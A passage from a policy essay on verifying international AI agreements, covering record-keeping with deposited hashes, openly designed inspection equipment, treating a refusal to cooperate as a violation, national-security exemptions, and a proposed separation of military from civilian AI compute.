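3. *Keep records from the first day.* South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before it admitted inspectors. It had destroyed many of the design documents, but the IAEA could use the production records of its uranium plant to check that no material was missing. A classified AI project that kept its job logs and deposited hashes of them with a neutral body could be checked years later. One that deleted them could not.
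4. *Design the monitoring equipment in the open.* American and Chinese engineers could develop taps and a guarded room with published models before either side has a secret to protect. During an inspection, the host could supply several identical devices. The inspectors would choose some at random to take home and examine, and leave the others to handle secret data and never leave the site.
5. *Decide what a refusal means.* Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. Otherwise a government could answer every awkward request by pointing to its secrecy laws.

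The fifth rule needs protection from domestic politics. The US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and forbids sending samples abroad for analysis. Any country could adopt similar exceptions, and one country's exceptions encourage its rivals to adopt their own.

Governments could also separate military AI from the rest. Vaynman and Volpe, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for instance by running them on distinct hardware. They see this as a substitute for traditional arms control, which they think would intrude too far on military and economic secrets. Separation could also limit the damage from classification,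 because a government could close its military clusters to inspectors and keep civilian ones open. Verifying a cap on training would still require counting the chips in the closed clusters, because otherwise a state could move its largest run there.
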